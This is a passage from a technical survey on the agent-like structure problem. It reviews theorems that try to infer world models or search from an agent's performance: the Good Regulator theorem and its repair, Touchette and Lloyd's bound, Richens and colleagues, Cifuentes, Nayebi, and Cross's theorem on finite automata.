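Harwood's example is a black box that contains a million-bit program and seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, the bound is m log₂ m, which reaches a million at about 63,000 entries. After about 31,500 correct answers, the box can't be using a table. It might still be computing some other function that has agreed so far. Harwood calls the result a very weak selection theorem.

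The exact bound depends on his definition, under which a table stores a representation of every input. For the 20-step table, with both actions equally common, the bound is about 50 million bits. A programmer who lists the rows in a fixed order can store only the actions, in about 2.1 million bits, but the size still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A more damaging objection, raised in the discussion of Harwood's argument, is that a program can compute part of a function and look up the rest. Harwood's own example is (x mod 10)², the square of a number's last digit. A program can find the last digit and then look up its square in a ten-row table, which gives the right answer for every whole number. Harwood counts this as computing the function because the program has captured something important about it. One commenter replied that almost all real programs mix computation with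 lookup, and that it matters far more which algorithm a program uses than whether it is a table.

The commenter seems right about the agent-like structure problem. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* describes an environment that sets addition problems with numbers of up to ten digits. A complete table of answers would need 10²⁰ rows. A short adding routine gives the same answers, but it is a reflex, with no memory from one sum to the next. Excluding tables therefore still leaves adders, mixtures and planners as possibilities. If language models are vast collections of circuits that are each short, as some have proposed, they are mixtures too.

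### Growing the world instead

Altair also suggested filtering by robustness. Any finite table runs out of rows in a large enough class of environments, while an agent may be able to handle situations nobody tested. Winter Cross, a research fellow at Dovetail, turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026).

Cross starts with a sequence of finite environments E₁, E₂, …, each containing the one before. No action leads from an older state to a newly added one. The set of goals can also grow. A policy's performance in Eₙ is its probability of success, summed over every pair of starting state and goal, and its robustness is how fast that sum grows with n.

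In this setting a lookup-table policy is a finite table plus a default action, d, for every input that the table lacks. Each input records the starting state and the goal, so the table covers only a finite number of pairs, C. For all other pairs the policy takes action d at every step, exactly as a policy that always takes d would. It follows that

perf(table, Eₙ) ≤ C + perf(always d, Eₙ).

A corridor with a row of red and green lamps, and a button of each colour, illustrates the bound. Pressing the colour of the nearest lamp takes you past it, and pressing the other colour drops you into a pit. Let Eₙ contain every row of up to n lamps. For n = 20 there are 2,097,150 rows, the same number as before. Always pressing red succeeds in only 20 of them, the all-red row of each length. A table that covers 1,000 rows and otherwise presses red succeeds in at most 1,020. A policy that presses the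 colour of the nearest lamp succeeds in every row.

The comparison is between orders of growth, which ignore constant factors, so if always pressing red worked in a fixed share of cases, however small, no policy would count as more robust. The inequality itself is more useful here because it excludes tables whenever a policy's lead over every constant policy grows without limit.

Cross next assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads the history and the goal symbol by symbol. Its final state determines the action. If the policy is more robust than every constant policy, it isn't a table, so at least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. If only one action were, the policy would be a finite table with that action as its default. An automaton with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only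 by going through cycles of states. Cross concludes that it must have at least two distinct "classifying" cycles, one for each of the two actions.

The loops are "distinct" only in a sense that lets one loop count twice. For example, an automaton that tracks only whether its input has an even or an odd number of symbols, and gives a different action for each, has a single loop through two states. The argument does establish that there is a loop of a kind that a table doesn't need, because a table's automaton only has to loop in its default state, after the input has run past the last row.

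This is very far from a world model or a search process. If each input ends with the nearest lamp, the policy in the corridor needs one state for "red" and one for "green", each with a loop back to itself. This policy satisfies the theorem, but it only reacts to its input, without predicting anything or comparing plans. Cross acknowledges this gap and reads the loops only as a sign that the policy exploits some pattern its inputs share. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack for memory. Cross suggests extending the result to Turing machines, or adding assumptions about the environment until the policy needs parts that work like a model or a search. Either way, the environments would have to change to meet Wentworth's criteria, because the policy can see their full state.

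### What Altair drops from Wentworth's picture, and what he adds

In Wentworth's picture, the system is a region of the same network of variables as everything else, whereas Altair's policy is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Altair gave up embeddedness, the fact that real agents are part of the world they act on, to have some chance of making progress. As a result, an enemy attacking the thermostat in his setting can block its actions or feed it false observations, but can't open it up and change its rule.

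Altair also leaves out distance. Separating the policy from the environment partly makes up for this, because a rock's own motions belong to the policy's side and don't count towards its score. To make up for the rest, he suggests scoring policies on increasingly distant parts of the environment, which would require environments with a notion of distance.

Altair's working definition of an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of the agent's values that is used to choose among those outcomes. Wentworth treats the goal as an input to the search process, which must accept a broad range of goals. A chess program with one fixed way of scoring positions seems to have all three of Altair's parts, but it isn't clear that it has a search process in Wentworth's sense.

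The other addition is the graded measure, struct. So far it has a type (it takes a policy and returns a number between 0 and 1) but no definition, and the same is true of most of the other objects, including the performance score. A conjecture has to be true or false, so Altair doesn't yet have one, and Dovetail calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair's team hoped to define struct using algorithmic information theory, which measures objects by the length of the shortest program that produces them. An algorithm's distance from an ideal agent could then be given in bits.

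Such a distance would have to ignore differences of style. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* compares a loop-based insertion sort with a recursive one and argues that both are still insertion sort. The post proposes translating every program into a stricter language that has exactly one program for each method, though the translation might be uncomputable. Whoever designs the translation might also build the conclusion into it, which would make the theorem a tautology. One way to avoid these problems is to ignore architecture and measure only how much information about the world an optimal policy contains, as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) does.

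Flint's agent, which mixes modelling and planning in one loop, shows how much depends on the definition of agent structure. Its program is short, and the formalism doesn't penalise the extra computing time. If its plans converge as he argued, it passes both of Altair's filters. Altair's inequality covers every policy that passes, whereas Wentworth's "very likely" allows exceptions. So either struct gives this agent a degree close to 1, which would mean that agent structure doesn't require separate modules, or the theorem is false.

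## Existing theorems measured against the criteria

Nobody has proved a theorem of the form Altair wants, but several published theorems assume good performance and conclude something about what the agent knows. Wentworth assessed only the oldest of them, so judging the others means applying his checklist, which requires a conclusion about internal structure and an environment whose state can be partly hidden.

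### The Good Regulator theorem and its repair

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible has the same structure as the system it controls. In their setting, the system is in some state S, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible.

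The proof shows that whenever an optimal regulator responds to the same state in different ways, all those responses lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, the regulator could lower the entropy further by always choosing the outcome that is already more common. Varying the response is therefore needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state.

Here "model" means only that R is a function of S. Suppose a boiler has a setting that holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. A regulator that always picks this setting achieves an outcome entropy of 0, and it counts as a model of the weather even though its response carries 0 bits of information about the weather. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the many agents researchers in artificial life have built that apparently do their tasks without an internal model.

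Wentworth gives the theorem no credit because it establishes only behavioural equivalence. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he first addressed its smaller faults. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator sees S perfectly, so he let it see only some data X, and he replaced low entropy with high expected utility. The output of the simplest optimal regulator then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the states given the data. But the regulator only has to act as if it computed this posterior. Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result also holds for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) takes up that question and also lets the outcome depend partly on chance.

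His main repair splits the information into two rounds. The regulator receives X, keeps a summary M, then receives a second message Y and chooses R from M and Y alone. In effect, Y tells it which game it is playing. Wentworth proves that M must carry exactly the posterior, in some encoding, under these conditions:

- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- It has to store what it needs from X until Y arrives.
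- M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
- Whenever two values of X give different posteriors, there is some Y for which the best play differs.

The proof is short. If two values of X have the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem for every Y, so a minimal M doesn't distinguish them. If their posteriors differ, they require different actions for some Y, so M has to distinguish them.

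A driver in the town with 20 bridges hears a radio programme in the morning that reports which bridges are open, and learns in the afternoon where she has to go. If all patterns of open bridges are equally likely, and for any two patterns the best route to at least one destination differs, she has to remember 20 bits. To keep M minimal, she also has to forget the songs played between the reports. If she always drives to the station and only one bridge matters for that trip, 1 bit is enough.

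This is an advance because M is inside the regulator and its content follows from the range of tasks. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Q Home asked why the repaired theorem doesn't solve the problem. One reason is that behaviour can't show that M is minimal, since a driver who also remembers the songs takes the same routes. The theorem also assumes the bottleneck between memory and decision, whereas Wentworth wants a theorem that derives such separations. And the step from M and Y to R could be a lookup table with a row for every pair, so the theorem doesn't show that the regulator searches. Wentworth described the repair as a side project and was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system as well as its input–output behaviour.

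### Bits of steering and bits of information

In 2004, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound that applies to any controller, optimal or not. The world starts in state X, the controller takes action A, and the world ends in state X′. A "blind" policy is one whose action is independent of X. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Then

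H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A).

A controller that removes more than B bits of entropy must therefore have information about the state. To see why, note that knowing A can't raise the entropy of X′ on average, so

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ I(X; A) + [H(X | A) − H(X′ | A)].

The bracket is an average over actions. Each term is the reduction that one fixed action achieves on the states in which the controller takes it, and this can't exceed B. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, points out that the best blind reduction depends on the starting distribution. A controller that can see selects the states on which it takes each action, so B has to cover every starting distribution.

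A guessing game illustrates the bound. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player sees the first few bits. The player, who wants the computer's output to have low entropy, types those bits and fills in the rest with ones. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked.

| Bits seen | Output entropy (bits) | Information the theorem certifies (bits) |
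|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

The last column depends on B, which is 1 bit in this game. Typing a fixed string can only merge that string with 00000, which removes at most 1 bit of entropy. It removes exactly 1 bit if the computer picks only between those two strings, equally often. Typing strings at random does no better. A player who sees all five bits cuts the entropy from 5 bits to 0, so the theorem guarantees that she uses at least 5 − 1 = 4 bits, though she actually uses 5. If she sees three bits or fewer, she removes less than 1 bit of entropy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that she uses any.

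The same approach fails for Wentworth's own measure of steering, the average code length under a target distribution, and for expected utility. Both are averages over pairs of starting state and action, so some single pair gives the largest possible improvement. If the world always starts in that pair's state, a blind policy that always takes that pair's action achieves this improvement. No controller can do better, however much it sees, so the bound never implies that a controller has any information.

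A 2026 extension, written during a Dovetail research fellowship, avoids this by comparing the controller with the best less-informed policy in the same world. It measures success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a goal distribution, and its bound contains a correction term. In one example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent has to go out suitably equipped. An agent that knows nothing about the weather can only guess whether to take an umbrella, which leaves it 1 bit from the goal. An agent that is suitably equipped 99% of the time is less than 0.02 bits away, and the extended theorem implies that it has information about the weather. The original bound implies nothing here, because a blind policy of staying at home every day always fails, which makes the outcome certain and removes the full 1 bit of entropy, while the successful agent removes only 0.92 bits.

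Both results allow hidden state, but neither proves anything about internal structure. A player who sees all five bits can choose each action from a 32-row table, and her actions then have the same mutual information with the computer's string as if she had reasoned about it.

### Reading transition probabilities from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can reconstruct the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The agent sees the state, and its policy is deterministic. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success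 is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose a warehouse robot's gripper lifts a crate with an unknown probability. The robot may press a left button and then make 100 attempts, of which at most k must succeed, or press a right button and make 100 attempts, of which more than k must succeed. It can't influence how often the gripper works, so it should press the button for the likelier result. If it presses right for small k, left for large k, and changes over near k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

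|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 that can handle goals of depth 901, so even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. When P is 0.001, the bound for the first agent is 0.0047, almost five times the probability.

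Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n.

The result is different for myopic agents, which only have to reach a goal on their next step. Richens and colleagues construct a single policy that is optimal for all such goals, whatever value a transition probability has between 0 and 1. The policy therefore contains no information about that probability, so the best possible error bound is 1.

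The main theorem fails Wentworth's checklist on two counts. It assumes a fully observed environment, which he explicitly rules out, and its "world model" is a set of probabilities that an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They consider it an advantage that their procedure works for any architecture and needs no access to the agent's internals. But this also means that a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions.

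*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. The agent may choose at random if its failure rate is below 1/2. Without that limit, it could toss a coin between the two buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. For 100 attempts, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 as before, the error bound is about 0.079.

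For deterministic agents, the goals Cifuentes needs are also much simpler, such as a choice between one success and several failures in a row. If an optimal agent would rather try for seven failures in a row than one success, but would rather try for one success than eight failures in a row, the probability of success must lie between about 0.188 and 0.203. With goals like these, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

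Cifuentes also allows hidden state, which seems to meet Wentworth's requirement, but the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. Moving at random is then an optimal way to make the attempts, and Cifuentes remarks that the only "reasoning" is the agent's choice of branch at the first step. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which could then achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the result false. The premise covers every goal up to a given depth, and a system that only moved at random would fail many of them. But the proof uses only the either-or goals, which require very little steering, because a system could do as well as possible on them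 by comparing two probabilities and then moving at random.

### What an optimal policy reveals

General agents have to succeed at many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what a policy reveals if it is optimal for just one reward function. (An earlier version of the paper was called *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*.) The world has n states and m actions, and every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. The policy sees the full state and has no memory or randomness. For any reward function that isn't constant, it carries exactly

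n log₂ m bits

about its environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

The proof takes any two policies and, in every state where they choose different actions, swaps the consequences of those two actions. This turns each world in which one policy is optimal into a world in which the other is, without changing the volume of the set of worlds. Each of the 4¹⁰ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties take up no volume, so each share is 1/4¹⁰, or 1/2²⁰, and learning which policy is optimal gives 20 bits.

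Twenty bits is very little information about such a world, which takes 360 independent transition probabilities to describe. A lookup table for the policy also holds exactly 20 bits, since it has ten rows and each stores one of four actions, which takes 2 bits. A planner that works out the same policy from a map conveys the same 20 bits through its actions, so we can't tell the planner from the table by counting bits. Harwood and colleagues accept this, and write that their result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal world model.

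### The best case for partial credit

Nayebi's theorems better deserve partial credit because some of them are about memory. The world has hidden state, and the agent must bet on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Nayebi bounds only the average regret, over a distribution of histories and bets, so the agent may choose at random and may do badly on some bets.

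Suppose that the driver reaches the same junction after one of two radio reports. After one report, the bridge ahead is open with probability 0.8, and after the other with probability 0.2. If her memory is the same in both cases, she has to bet the same way in both. Betting "open" is optimal in one case, but in the other it wins 20% of the time when she could have won 80%, a regret of 0.75. Her average regret is 0.375, and randomising doesn't lower it. In general,

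average regret ≥ q · c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

Here q is the share of cases in which her memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, and γ is the minimum distance of the probabilities from 1/2. In the example, q = 1 and γ = 0.3. An agent with lower regret must merge such histories less often.

This conclusion is about the agent's internal state, because both histories end with the same observation and the bets can differ only because of something the agent has stored. A table that maps only the latest observation to a bet fails. But a table that stores a bet for every complete history passes, because it keeps all histories distinct. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret have the same memory states up to relabelling, if neither keeps distinctions it doesn't need. As with Wentworth's repair, we can't tell from behaviour whether this condition holds.

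The result on "informational modularity" sounds closer to what Wentworth wants. If the bets fall into separate blocks, such as bets about bridges and bets about rain, low overall regret forces the memory to keep the distinctions that each block requires. With an average regret of 0.01, two equally common blocks and γ = 0.3, the share of merged cases in each block is at most about 5%. But the theorem doesn't require a separate part of the memory for each block. A memory with four states, numbered 1 to 4, can record whether the bridge is open and whether it is raining without any part that holds only one of these facts, so there would be no module for Wentworth's Markov blanket to enclose.

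Nayebi's "predictive world model" is likewise any mechanism sufficient to determine the probabilities of the tested events. Simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below 1/2. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. With ten different lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 0.05.

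A more serious problem is that these bets don't require the agent to steer anything. The test fixes the actions, and the bet has no effect on the world, so a forecaster who never acts could satisfy the premise. Nayebi argues that fixing the actions loses no generality, because any agent can commit to a plan before it acts. Still, the theorem derives predictive memory from skill at prediction, while Wentworth wants to derive it from skill at steering. The theorem deserves some credit for the world-model half of his conclusion, because it shows that certain information must be in the agent's memory, but none for the half about search.

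The table below also includes Cross's theorem about finite automata.

| Result | Assumed environment | What is inferred | Reaches internal structure? | Reaches search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | One step, state fully seen | One response per state | No | No |
| *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | Two rounds of data, state may be hidden | Memory holds the posterior | Partly; assumes a minimal bottleneck | No |
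| Touchette and Lloyd, and the 2026 extension | One step, state may be hidden | Mutual information between action and world | No | No |
| Richens and colleagues | Finite, fully seen | Transition probabilities, from choices | No | No |
| Cifuentes | Finite, may be hidden | Transition probabilities, from choices | No | No |
| Harwood and colleagues | Finite, fully seen, random transition probabilities | n log₂ m bits | No | No |
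| Nayebi, on memory | Finite, may be hidden | Distinctions that memory must keep | Partly; any encoding will do | No |
| Cross | Growing sequence of finite worlds, fully seen | Loops that classify inputs | Yes, but only loops | No |
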